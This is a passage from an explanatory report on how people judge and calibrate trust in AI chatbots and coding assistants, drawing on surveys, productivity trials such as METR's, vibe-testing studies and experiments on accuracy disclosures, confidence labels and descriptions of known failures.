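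This rule can still lead people to stop too soon. If the system errs 10% of the time, users should keep checking indefinitely, yet 14% of them would see 19 correct answers in a row (0.9¹⁹) and stop checking. They may never find out that the system is worse than they thought, because they would no longer see its errors, whereas users who are too suspicious can correct their view through further checks.

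The German-speaking participants also described how hallucinations had affected their trust. Trust had not changed for 49%, had fallen slightly for 20% and had fallen a lot for 31%. Some of this loss happened during the survey, which showed participants an example of a hallucination. One participant wrote that seeing it made them feel insecure about every answer AI had ever given them. The 49% may include people who never trusted AI much, because some participants said they had been sceptical from the start.

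A quarter of participants said they decided whether to verify an answer by considering what could go wrong if it were false. One trusted the information "100%" if a mistake would not matter, but only "70-80%" if the answer had to be correct. Higher stakes do not make the system less accurate, but they do raise how confident a user should be before relying on an answer. The participant was probably describing reliance and calling it trust, which is easy to do in a survey that asks about trust in general. Important questions may also be harder, in which case lower trust in those answers would be justified.

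### People who went looking for problems

People usually check a particular answer that they want to use. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead asked 254 people in the US to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Using the researchers' probing tool, participants could talk to the chatbot about anything and flag whatever they found. They held 551 conversations, mostly on topics from their everyday use.

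Participants often failed to find the problems they expected. Afterwards, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy overall than they had before, whether or not they had found a problem. Those who had trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag anything.

According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, many participants treated their session with the chatbot as a personal audit and assumed it was reliable if nothing went wrong. They often looked for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts, and could overlook subtler ones, such as implicit social bias.

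Finding no problems is a good reason to trust a chatbot only if the search would probably have found them. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot has a serious bias. Finding nothing should lower that chance to 9% if her questions would reveal such a bias 90% of the time, but only to 44% if they would reveal it 20% of the time. Tolsdorf and colleagues conclude that ordinary users worry about the right problems but are poorly equipped to find them, so their searches are probably closer to the second case.

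It can also be reasonable to trust a chatbot more after finding a problem. A user who begins with a uniform prior expects half of the answers to be good. If she then sees nine good answers and one bad one, her estimate should rise to 83%. But users are mistaken if they treat one quality as evidence of another. Tolsdorf and colleagues found that people judged trustworthiness largely by how well the chatbot performed and how useful it was, but a helpful answer about a recipe is little evidence of whether the chatbot treats people fairly.

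People might come to trust a chatbot more after any pleasant conversation with it, so the search itself may not have caused the rise. The researchers think trust can grow quickly even among users who were sceptical at first.

### Where the 66% figure comes from

The University of Melbourne, with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024. People often cite the survey as showing that 66% of employees rely on AI output without checking it. The original figure is in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). The question began "At your work, how often have you…", and one of the items completing it was "Relied on AI output without evaluating the information".

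34% of employees said they never skipped a check, 24% said they rarely did, and 42% said they did so sometimes, often or very often. The 66% who did not say never include both people who skipped a check once and people who never check.

The meaning of this figure changed as people repeated it. According to the survey's own summary, two in three employees "report relying on AI output without evaluating the information it provides", which sounds like a habit. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* then cites the survey as finding that 66% of employees rely on the output of language models without verifying its accuracy. But the survey asked about AI tools in general, not just language models. Evaluating is also broader than verifying, since a reader can evaluate an answer without looking anything up.

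Nearly everyone who uses AI often will eventually have to say yes when asked whether they have ever used an answer without checking it. A worker who checks a random 95% of the answers she uses has a 64% chance of having skipped at least one check by her twentieth answer (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a chance above 99% after 100 answers.

The same survey asked how often employees verify the accuracy of AI output before using it. 56% said most of the time or always, and 4% said never. If the same people answered both questions, at least 22% of them usually or always verify output but have also relied on it without evaluating it. Employees with AI training were more likely than those without to report both complacent or inappropriate use (63% compared with 46%) and regularly engaging critically with AI (53% compared with 40%).

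Other results give better reasons for concern. A large group, 42%, at least sometimes relies on AI output without evaluating it. More than half of employees (56%) said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, and that figure includes only mistakes they knew about. Among students, 76% had relied on AI output in their studies without evaluating it.

### Why the surveys disagree

Estimates of how many people always check range from 1.4% to 38%.

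| Survey | Who answered | How they answered | Always check | Never check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | US adults | In their own words | 13% | 18% (answered "no") |
| Warren and colleagues | US adults who use AI at least monthly | Frequency of seven separate steps | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* | German-speaking volunteers | Multiple-choice and open questions | 38% | 11% |
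| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI at work, 47 countries | Frequency scale | 56% (includes "most of the time") | 4% |

Wording probably explains much of the gap between the two American surveys. People can easily say they "always" check, but few would claim to take several steps after every answer. A list also reminds people of things they might not have thought of as checking, such as mentioning an answer to a colleague. That may be why so few of the people shown a list said they never verify.

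Survey figures also depend on how researchers group people who check only sometimes. F-Secure (2026), a company that sells security software, reports that 70.1% of the users it surveyed check AI output only sometimes, rarely or never. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 75% said they check at least sometimes. Both figures would be correct if about 30% of people checked often, 45% sometimes and 25% rarely or never, because both include the people who check sometimes.

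The surveys also cover different uses. Some people told Kelley and colleagues that they did not check because they used AI only for entertainment or other unimportant things. Gillespie and colleagues asked employees about work, where a mistake can reach a client or a manager. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39% said an important or high-stakes subject motivated them to double-check. So a person can give different answers about whether she checks homework, holiday plans and medicines without changing her opinion of the chatbot.

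The choice of participants may explain the high figure among German speakers. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites a survey by the consulting firm EY in which only 27% of users in Germany verified AI content. A quarter of the paper's own participants were students, and several participants who always verified AI content did so mainly for academic or professional work.

People probably also exaggerate how careful they are. Gillespie and colleagues warn that even an anonymous survey may understate careless use, because respondents want to look good. In the F-Secure survey, 89.5% accepted full or partial responsibility for checking, so most of those who admit they don't check are admitting they fall short of their own standard. The order of questions may also lead people to overstate how much they check. Kelley and colleagues asked about checking just after asking how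 often AI makes mistakes and listing five kinds of mistake.

Some people's answers about checking contradict each other. A few of the German-speaking participants said they verified everything but also admitted accepting AI-written summaries uncritically. Warren and colleagues' respondents leaned slightly towards agreeing both that they often double-check answers (3.4 on a five-point scale) and that they don't fact-check unless something seems obviously false (3.1). However, the people who agreed with the first statement may not be the ones who agreed with the second.

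### More use, but not more trust

Use of AI has grown quickly. In a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026, 49% of US adults said they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, 2026). Roughly a quarter said they use them daily (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Searching for information was among the most common uses, at about four in ten adults. Kelley and colleagues cite Ipsos polling in which the share of Americans who said they never use AI dropped from 26% in November 2025 to 17% in April 2026.

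Opinions of AI did not improve as use grew. In a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, 47% of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Among all adults, the share rose from 31% to nearly 40%, according to Semafor, and only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), 63% of Americans had used AI, while 58% had little or no trust in it.

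These questions don't measure whether people expect a chatbot's next answer to be right. Someone may think AI harms society because it works well enough to take her job, and someone who distrusts technology companies may still think their chatbots are accurate.

A Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026 asked Americans how often they trust information that AI generates. AI Directory (2026) reports that 3% said almost all of the time, 18% most of the time, 49% only some of the time and 27% hardly ever. In the same poll, 51% said they use AI for research. So at least 27% of Americans, more than half of those who use AI for research, do so while trusting its information only some of the time or hardly ever.

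It may be sensible to use a chatbot without trusting it much, since a person can benefit from using it to find leads and then checking the important ones. The poll did not measure how accurate the answers were, so it cannot show whether people trusted AI too little or too much.

Gillespie and colleagues found in their survey that people in emerging economies use and trust AI more than people in advanced economies: 80% use it regularly and 57% trust it, compared with 58% and 39%. But in the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, employees' use of AI rose while their average trust in AI at work fell from 4.5 to 4.3. In Brazil, the share who trusted it fell from 77% to 56%.

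Gillespie and colleagues suggest that employees became more realistic after they encountered hallucinations and other errors. This is plausible, but the change may also reflect what people were judging. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so people in the two surveys probably had different tools in mind when they were asked about AI at work.

### Does use create trust, or trust create use?

People who find AI useful tend to trust it more. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, the odds of trusting AI results were 21 times as high among people who considered AI very or extremely useful as among those who considered it not useful, after adjusting for other attitudes and use. If 10% of the second group trusted the results, for example, 70% of the first group would. People who used AI only for personal tasks had 2.3 times the odds of trusting the results compared with people who did not use AI.

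These numbers come from a cross-sectional survey, which questions people at a single time, so they cannot show whether good experiences with AI came before trust in it. Good experiences may have made people trust AI, or people who already trusted it may have been more willing to use it. A general enthusiasm for new technology could also have led people both to use AI and to trust it. People who were very familiar with generative AI had higher odds of trusting its results than those who were not familiar with it, but also higher odds of saying that it often makes mistakes.

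Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 US adults from the summer of 2026. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all respondents. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48% right. Guessing would give 50% on average, although people who could decline to answer might score lower without being misinformed.

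The survey shows that daily users are more confident but not noticeably better informed. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said that use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than knowledge. Confident people may instead be more likely to become daily users, which could explain the result even if use doesn't increase confidence.

Repeating a survey with new respondents does not show how trust changes with experience, because the population of users also changes. Suppose 30% of adults use chatbots and 60% of those users trust the answers. A year later, another 20% of adults have started using chatbots, and 30% of the newcomers trust the answers. Trust among users has fallen from 60% to 48%, although nobody has changed their mind. When disappointed users quit, the share of users who trust the answers rises. To measure the effect of experience, researchers would have to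 follow the same people over time and record what they checked and what they found.

Surveys about checking depend on people's memories, but *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) recorded when participants moved the mouse over a chatbot's citations. Participants who did this more tended to rate the answers as less trustworthy. Doubt may have prompted them to check, or checking may have made them doubtful, since some of the citations were random and unrelated to the answer.

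Experiments that randomly assign who learns the truth can distinguish between these explanations. In the adviser experiment by Jones and colleagues, described in the previous section, feedback increased reliance on an adviser that had always been right and reduced reliance on one that had always been wrong. If ordinary checks work the same way, they can raise or lower trust depending on what people find, and a survey that records only how often people check would not show which happened.

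## Programmers: their own test prompts, time saved and trust

Programmers find out sooner and more often than most people whether an AI system was right. They can run the code it wrote, read the error message and try again within a few minutes. This lets them make many quick spot checks and get the kind of feedback on correctness that made people wary of a bad adviser in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. If checking a few answers can give people accurate beliefs about AI, it should do so in programming.

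Many technical users also test models on purpose. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied vibe-testing, or judging a model informally with one's own prompts and criteria. They surveyed 51 volunteers from sites such as X and Reddit, nearly all of them AI specialists or other technical workers. They found that 82% had vibe-tested models and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. People who volunteer for such a survey probably test models more than most programmers do.

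### What people vary when they test a model

The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news articles. They used two language models to pick out the individual tests, then corrected the results by hand. (They had chosen those two models by vibe-testing.)

People's prompts differed in the kind of task, its complexity, how much background they gave and how strict their requirements were. Some also named the audience for the answer. One programmer might ask for a function that sorts a list, while another might paste in a file from her own project and ask for a fix that doesn't change the rest of the file.

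They also used different criteria to judge the answers. In the survey, 92% said they looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well an answer fitted their way of working. The public comparisons also mentioned tone, how much effort an answer took to read, how a model handled vague requests and whether its answers were consistent when it was asked again. Two people can therefore agree that both answers are correct and still prefer different models.

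To see how much these choices matter, Itzhak and colleagues invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, each with a set of preferences. They took 100 short programming problems from a benchmark and had a language model rewrite each problem as each user might have asked it. Two models then answered each version, and AI judges decided which answer the user would prefer. If only one answer passed the benchmark's automatic tests, it won outright.

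The table shows how often GPT-5.1, a leading OpenAI model from late 2025, beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller one from the same company.

| Simulated user | Standard prompts | Reworded, with nothing personal added | Personalized prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

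GPT-5.1 tended to answer the standard prompts with brief solutions, while the smaller model explained its answers like a tutor, which suited the beginner. When the prompt made clear what a beginner wanted, GPT-5.1 did much better. Rewording the prompts without adding personal details changed little, so the personal details probably caused the reversal.

The standard prompts were the same for all four users, so the range from 1% to 91% in that column comes almost entirely from their criteria. The column also implies that the two models were about equally accurate. Whenever only one answer was correct, it won for every user, so GPT-5.1 can have been the only correct model on at most about 1% of the problems, and the smaller model on at most about 8%. On roughly nine problems in ten, both models were right or both were wrong, and the judges chose by style. A programmer who concludes that the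 winner makes fewer mistakes is therefore relying on a comparison that mostly measured style.

AI models made all these choices, and the judges for this pair were the two models being compared and a third model. GPT-5.1 also rewrote the prompts, though the results were mostly similar when another model did so. As a check, six graduate students compared a small sample of answers. They agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on standard prompts, but they made only eight comparisons on personalized prompts, and those results were inconclusive. None of the students' comparisons involved this pair of models. The experiment shows that a preference can reverse when the prompt changes, but not how often that happens to real programmers. The beginner's preference between two sizes of another model, Qwen3, did not change.

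### Ten prompts and two models

Even with well-chosen prompts and fair criteria, a short test leaves a lot to chance. Suppose a programmer gives ten prompts to two models and each time picks the answer she prefers. If the models are equally good for her purposes, each result is like a coin flip. The chance that one of them wins at least seven of the ten is

2 × (120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 34%.

The numbers in brackets count the ways to win exactly seven, eight, nine and ten prompts, and the 2 is there because either model could be the winner.

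| Score on ten prompts | Chance of a result at least this lopsided between equal models | Chance that the winner is really better, starting from a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | 75% | 73% |
| 7 to 3 | 34% | 89% |
| 8 to 2 | 11% | 97% |
| 9 to 1 | 2% | 99% |

The last column assumes a uniform prior, under which a huge gap between the models is no less likely than a small one, so it may look more encouraging than it should. If she is comparing two leading models, she should expect them to be close, and a score of 7 to 3 should then move her less. She may still be right to choose the winner, since she has to use one of them and a wrong choice does little harm if they are nearly equal. But she would be wrong to tell her colleagues that one model is clearly better.

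Small differences between models are hard for a programmer to detect with only a few test prompts. If one model is better on 60% of her prompts, the other will still come out ahead in 17% of ten-prompt tests. She would need about 200 prompts for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. She would need more if all the prompts came from one project, because she learns less from similar prompts.

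Repeated testing adds to the problem. A programmer who compares her usual model with a new one every month has a 90% chance of seeing at least one new model win by 7 to 3 or more within a year, even if none of them is better. If she switches whenever this happens, she will credit each new model with improving her work, whether or not it did.

Some people surveyed by Itzhak and colleagues reuse the same test prompts for each new model. This makes comparisons fairer, as long as the prompts stay private. A prompt that becomes well known can end up in a model's training, as seems to have happened with the question about the letters in "strawberry".

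Suppose strong models pass a certain test 90% of the time and weak ones 30%, and a user thinks a new model is equally likely to be either. If the test is private, a pass raises the chance that the model is strong to 75%. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that the developers trained the model on this very question, in which case even a weak model passes. Strong models then pass 98% of the time and weak ones 86%, so a pass raises the chance only to 53%. A failure lowers the chance to 12.5% in both cases, because a model that fails evidently had not learned the answer. A famous test prompt can therefore still expose a weak model, but a pass is only slight evidence of a strong one. Changing the prompt's details may restore some of its value, as it did for the "strawberry" question.

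### Believing that AI saves time

Running code helps a programmer learn whether it works. She can't learn from this whether AI saved her time, because she never sees how long the same task would have taken without AI.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured this difference in a randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from major open-source projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task.

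Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% range from 2% to 39%. Yet the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, according to Dubach (2026). On those figures, a developer who spent two hours on a task with AI would think she had saved half an hour, when she had lost about 20 minutes. The sample was small and the tools date from the first half of 2025, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to current models. The developers' mistaken belief is more interesting, because they were experienced and were judging their own work shortly after doing it.

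METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

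The researchers think AI probably helped more than this, because the people and tasks that benefit most from it were missing from the trial. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have deterred them. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish "in just 2 hours" but would take 20 hours by hand.

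These developers may well have been right about those tasks. But someone who always works with AI gets no new evidence about how long the work takes without it. Similarly, a user who stops checking a chatbot's answers after a run of good ones gets no new evidence about its accuracy.

If the later estimate for the returning developers is about right, a developer who believed throughout 2025 that AI made her 20% faster would have been badly wrong early in the year and roughly correct by the end. Her belief would have become accurate because the tools improved, without her learning anything. Researchers who measured only the later period might conclude that experience had taught her to estimate the speedup accurately.

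Developers' estimates have since grown. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower figures for how much more valuable their work had become, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question's wording.

The two questions can have very different answers. In an example similar to one from METR, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive display of her data in one day instead of three. She worked three times as fast, but if the display is worth only half a day's work to the project, she would have done better not to build it. Low-value tasks that AI speeds up can make people feel much more productive than they are.

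METR has doubts about the answers. Seven people gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater gain in value. The researchers could look at public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR e-mailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. People who had used AI tools for longer or used them more reported larger gains, while METR's own staff reported the smallest of any group. Experienced users may gain more, and METR's staff may do work that AI helps with less. But the staff also knew about the 2025 trial, and the researchers lean towards the view that this made their estimates more accurate.

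Broader evidence shows a similar but weaker pattern. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, found that studies based on people's perceptions gave more positive results than those with objective measurements. People can also like a tool without thinking it saves them much time. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), which used answers from 2,898 engineers, 86% were satisfied with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied although it saved them only half an hour a week.

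Trials that require developers to work without AI may become rarer as fewer developers agree to take part. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, everyone worked with AI on the same task. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. This design avoids the problem of developers refusing to work without AI and measures progress between models, but it cannot measure how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

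### Does using AI correct the mistake?

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether using AI makes people better at judging how much time it saves. Their three studies involved 2,691 US adults, not programmers in particular, and used simple tasks such as finding a spelling mistake, adding up numbers or writing a short product review. The assistant was GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

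In one study, some people predicted how long tasks would take, and others did the tasks either alone or with AI. People predicted that AI would save 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance. Their predictions for working alone were accurate, at 99 seconds compared with an actual 94, but they expected tasks to take 43 seconds with AI, and those took 86. Much of that time was spent writing the prompt and reading the reply. On the easier versions of the tasks, people with AI were ten seconds slower than people without it.

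AI may also have made the answers slightly better. The researchers discarded 4.7% of the answers from people working alone as wrong or careless, compared with 2.3% from people using AI.

In another study, researchers randomly assigned 592 people to start with two tasks using AI, two tasks alone, or no tasks. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The easy tasks were on average quicker to do alone, but people who had started with AI were less inclined to agree with this, so using AI had made their beliefs less accurate.

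Because participants were assigned to groups at random, enthusiasm for AI cannot explain the difference. The effect on beliefs was modest, since participants in general still agreed that the easy tasks were quicker alone. The experiment covered only a few minutes of use, and months of work might have a different effect. But like the developers, its participants could not compare working with AI to working alone, because each person did only one of these in the first part. More experience of the same kind would not have supplied the comparison.

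A programmer could test whether AI saves her time by listing similar tasks, tossing a coin for each to decide whether to use AI, and timing them all. She would need many tasks, because programming times vary greatly. Even with 16 developers and 246 tasks, METR's first trial only narrowed the slowdown from AI to between 2% and 39%.

### Using a tool without trusting it

Most programmers now use AI, and few trust it without conditions. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, received 30,903 responses to its latest annual survey. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that 83% of respondents use at least one AI tool at work. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports how far respondents trust AI output in their work.

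| Answer | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily check the output | 48% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions | 16% |
| I trust it only for low-risk tasks | 16% |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

Stack Overflow reports that the combined share of respondents with "some level of trust" in AI rose from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026, but the two figures are not comparable because the answer options changed. A programmer who thought AI was often inaccurate would have counted as distrustful in 2025, but in 2026 she could choose the most popular answer, that she trusts AI when she can easily check its output, and be included in the 87%.

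An earlier fall in trust is also uncertain. In Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), the share who trusted AI's accuracy dropped from 40% to 29% (the company's 2026 report gives the 2025 figure as 31%). But Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) notes that the 2025 survey offered a neutral answer for the first time, which would have drawn some people away from the other answers. Programmers may have lost trust in 2025 and regained it in 2026, but these numbers aren't enough to establish that. The sample also isn't random, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out, because Stack Overflow finds respondents mainly through its own website, blog and e-mail list.

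The most popular answer describes reliance more than trust, because easy checking reduces the harm from a tool's mistakes without making them less likely. A programmer can therefore sensibly use a tool all day while expecting it to fail often.

Suppose a function takes *T* minutes to write by hand, and asking AI for it and testing the result takes *c* minutes. If the AI's version is wrong, she throws it away and writes her own. With a chance *p* that the AI is right, trying it first takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* minutes on average, which is less than *T* as long as

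*p* > *c*/*T*.

If a function takes 30 minutes to write by hand and five minutes to request from an AI and test, the AI is worth trying when its chance of success is above 17%. A programmer who expects it to be right only 40% of the time still saves seven minutes per function on average. If requesting and testing took 27 minutes, she would need to expect a success rate above 90%.

This assumes she recognises a failure at once and gives up. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 45% of respondents named AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite" as a frustration, more than named any other. Suppose she spends another 20 minutes trying to repair each wrong answer before starting again by hand. The threshold then rises from 17% to 50%, and at a success rate of 40% she loses five minutes per function instead of saving seven. If she remembers the quick successes better than the long repairs,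 she could easily believe she is saving time. Errors that pass her tests will also make the tool seem more accurate than it is.

The tasks programmers give to AI fit this account. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know and 61% use it for debugging, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems. Programmers can spot many errors in familiar code by reading it, and they can rerun the tests as often as they like. In a live system, a mistake may reach customers before anyone has checked it.

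## What disclosure and product design do to users' judgement

Most people can't test a chatbot's answers as quickly as a programmer can run code, so they depend more on what the developer tells them about the system and on how the product presents its answers. Either can correct or worsen a false impression left by a few checks.

### Stated and observed accuracy

The simplest disclosure is a single figure, such as "90% accurate". *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether such a figure still matters once people have seen how a system performs. In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters wanted to see their dates again. For each of 40 cases, they made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own.

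The researchers told four groups that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases, and told a fifth group nothing. Everyone saw the same predictions. After 20 cases, participants learned their own accuracy and the model's, which was 80%.

Before this feedback, people told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than the others did. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. After the feedback, it explained 1.4%, which was still statistically significant. A bonus of 10 cents per correct prediction made no clear difference.

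In a second experiment, 757 people were told that the model's accuracy was either 60% or 90%, then saw it get either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases right. When the model got all 20 right, people who had been told 90% still followed it more than those who had been told 60%. When it got 55% right, the stated accuracy made no clear difference.

Ignoring a stated accuracy of 90% after seeing a model score 55% is good reasoning. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer out of 20 less than once in 10,000 tries, so the figure evidently did not apply to these cases. A score of 80% is much less surprising, since such a model would score 80% or lower 13% of the time. But a model that is right 60% of the time would get all 20 right less than once in 10,000 tries, so people who were told 60% and then saw a perfect record should have ignored the stated figure too. It still seemed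 to limit their trust.

In the first experiment, the feedback also made all ten groups (each stated figure with and without the bonus) agree with the model more often, even those who had heard 95% and then saw 80%. Yin and colleagues think people were comparing the model's performance with their own, because only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well. They suggest asking people to try a task before seeing the AI's answer, so that they learn how much they need the help. This would give people the comparison that some participants in the algorithm aversion experiments lacked.

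Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and showed each prediction with a confidence score, the model's estimate of the chance that the prediction was right. The table shows how many standard deviations each kind of information changed people's responses by after the feedback.

| Difference between groups | Estimated chance that a prediction is right | How often people switched to the model's answer |
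|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores of 80–100% instead of 50–80% | 0.56 | no clear effect |
| Stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Observed accuracy of 95% instead of 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Each percentage point of observed accuracy affected switching about three times as much as a point of stated accuracy, although observed accuracy came from only 20 cases. This fits the earlier suggestion that people read too much into their own small samples and give too little weight to large published ones. Relying on the small sample makes sense only if the published test covered different cases from the user's own, and she can't tell whether it did from a percentage alone.

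Participants had good reason to discount the confidence scores. In a quarter of the groups, every score was at least 80%, but the model got only 55% of the first 20 cases right. In another quarter, the scores were between 50% and 80%, but the model got 95% of the first 20 right.

### Confidence labels and warnings

Developers can also mark individual answers. Warren and colleagues tested "factuality indicators", cues about how reliable an answer is. In June 2025, they showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had no indicator. Others had a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or icons with a sentence saying, for example, that plant experts agree.

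People rated answers marked high-confidence slightly more accurate than those marked low-confidence, at 3.77 compared with 3.62 on a five-point scale. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by the same amount. The researchers had assigned the confidence marks without regard to whether the answers were right, and a high-confidence mark raised ratings of wrong answers about as much as ratings of right ones.

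Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer made a clear difference. Among those who had seen a confidence cue, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. On average, trust fell further among people who had seen a high-confidence cue.

These results show that people who see one answer can't tell an informative confidence label from an arbitrary one, so the benefit of labels depends on how well the developer matches them to the system's real errors. The results don't show that confidence labels are useless, because the labels in the experiment contained no information about correctness.

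People also disagree about what a confidence label means. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues heard a confidence percentage described as the chance that the answer is right, the share of the answer that is accurate, and the share that comes from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer and she didn't need to, so even an accurate label could lead her to check too little.

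In their May 2025 survey, Kelley and colleagues showed people possible notices about AI mistakes and asked them to highlight words they found helpful or liked, and words they found unhelpful or disliked. People consistently preferred advice to check the results over a warning that AI can make mistakes. In one short notice, "Verify the results" received four positive marks for every negative one, while the words saying that AI can make mistakes received 1.5.

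Respondents also liked phrases about AI constantly improving, which don't help people decide whether to accept an answer. The exercise did not separate liking a phrase from finding it helpful, and nobody measured whether any notice led people to check more or judge accuracy better. The results are therefore useful for learning what annoys people, but they are weak evidence about what improves calibration.

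A warning that AI can make mistakes is equally true of a system that errs on 1% of answers and one that errs on 40%. Most respondents already knew that AI makes mistakes, and some asked for more specific information. One wanted to know "how frequently AI is wrong", another which categories were more reliable, and others how to check an answer quickly.

### Scores by task and known failures

An invented example shows why the more specific information would help. A system gives a user 100 answers, half about cooking and half about tax. Two of the cooking answers and 18 of the tax answers are wrong. She has time to check 25 answers and catches every error among them.

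| What the developer discloses | What she checks | Errors she can expect to catch |
|---|---|---|
| The system is right 80% of the time | Any 25 answers | 5 of 20 |
| It is right 96% of the time on cooking and 64% on tax | 25 tax answers | 9 of 20 |
| It also gets 8 in 10 questions about moving abroad wrong | The 10 tax answers about moving abroad and 15 others about tax | about 12 of 20 |
| A mark on 25 doubtful answers, of which 15 are wrong | The marked answers | 15 of 20 |

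The marks help most in this example only because they are fairly accurate. If they were placed on 25 random answers, she would catch five errors, no more than with the overall score, and she might conclude that the other 75 answers were safe. Scores by task are easier for a developer to get right because they need only enough test questions of each kind.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested descriptions of an AI's known failures with 225 people. Each participant identified either fake hotel reviews, landscape types in satellite photographs or bird species. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answers, and others also saw a note whenever a case belonged to a type the AI often got wrong. A note might say that the model was right 20% of the time on such cases, or that it usually confused two species.

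The researchers scripted the AI's answers. It got 19 of 20 ordinary cases right, but only two of five cases of one difficult type and one of five of another. Participants who had its help were told it was 90% accurate, although it got only 73% of their cases right.

On the reviews and the birds, people with the AI and the notes were more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 and 8 percentage points respectively. There was no clear difference on the satellite photographs, where people were already right about 90% of the time. But people with the AI and the notes were not clearly more accurate overall than people with the AI and no notes on any of the three tasks. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

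The note helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. The AI nearly always got these wrong, and people who saw its answers without a note did worse than people who worked alone. The note removed this harm, because people could tell the birds apart once they knew to look for themselves.

On the hotel reviews, the notes did not help people with the difficult cases. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Yet each review was either genuine or fake, so participants could have reversed the AI's answers, as the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment could have done with the always-wrong adviser. Someone who accepted the AI's answers on ordinary reviews and reversed them on the two difficult types would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Participants' average accuracy was lower than the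 AI's 73%.

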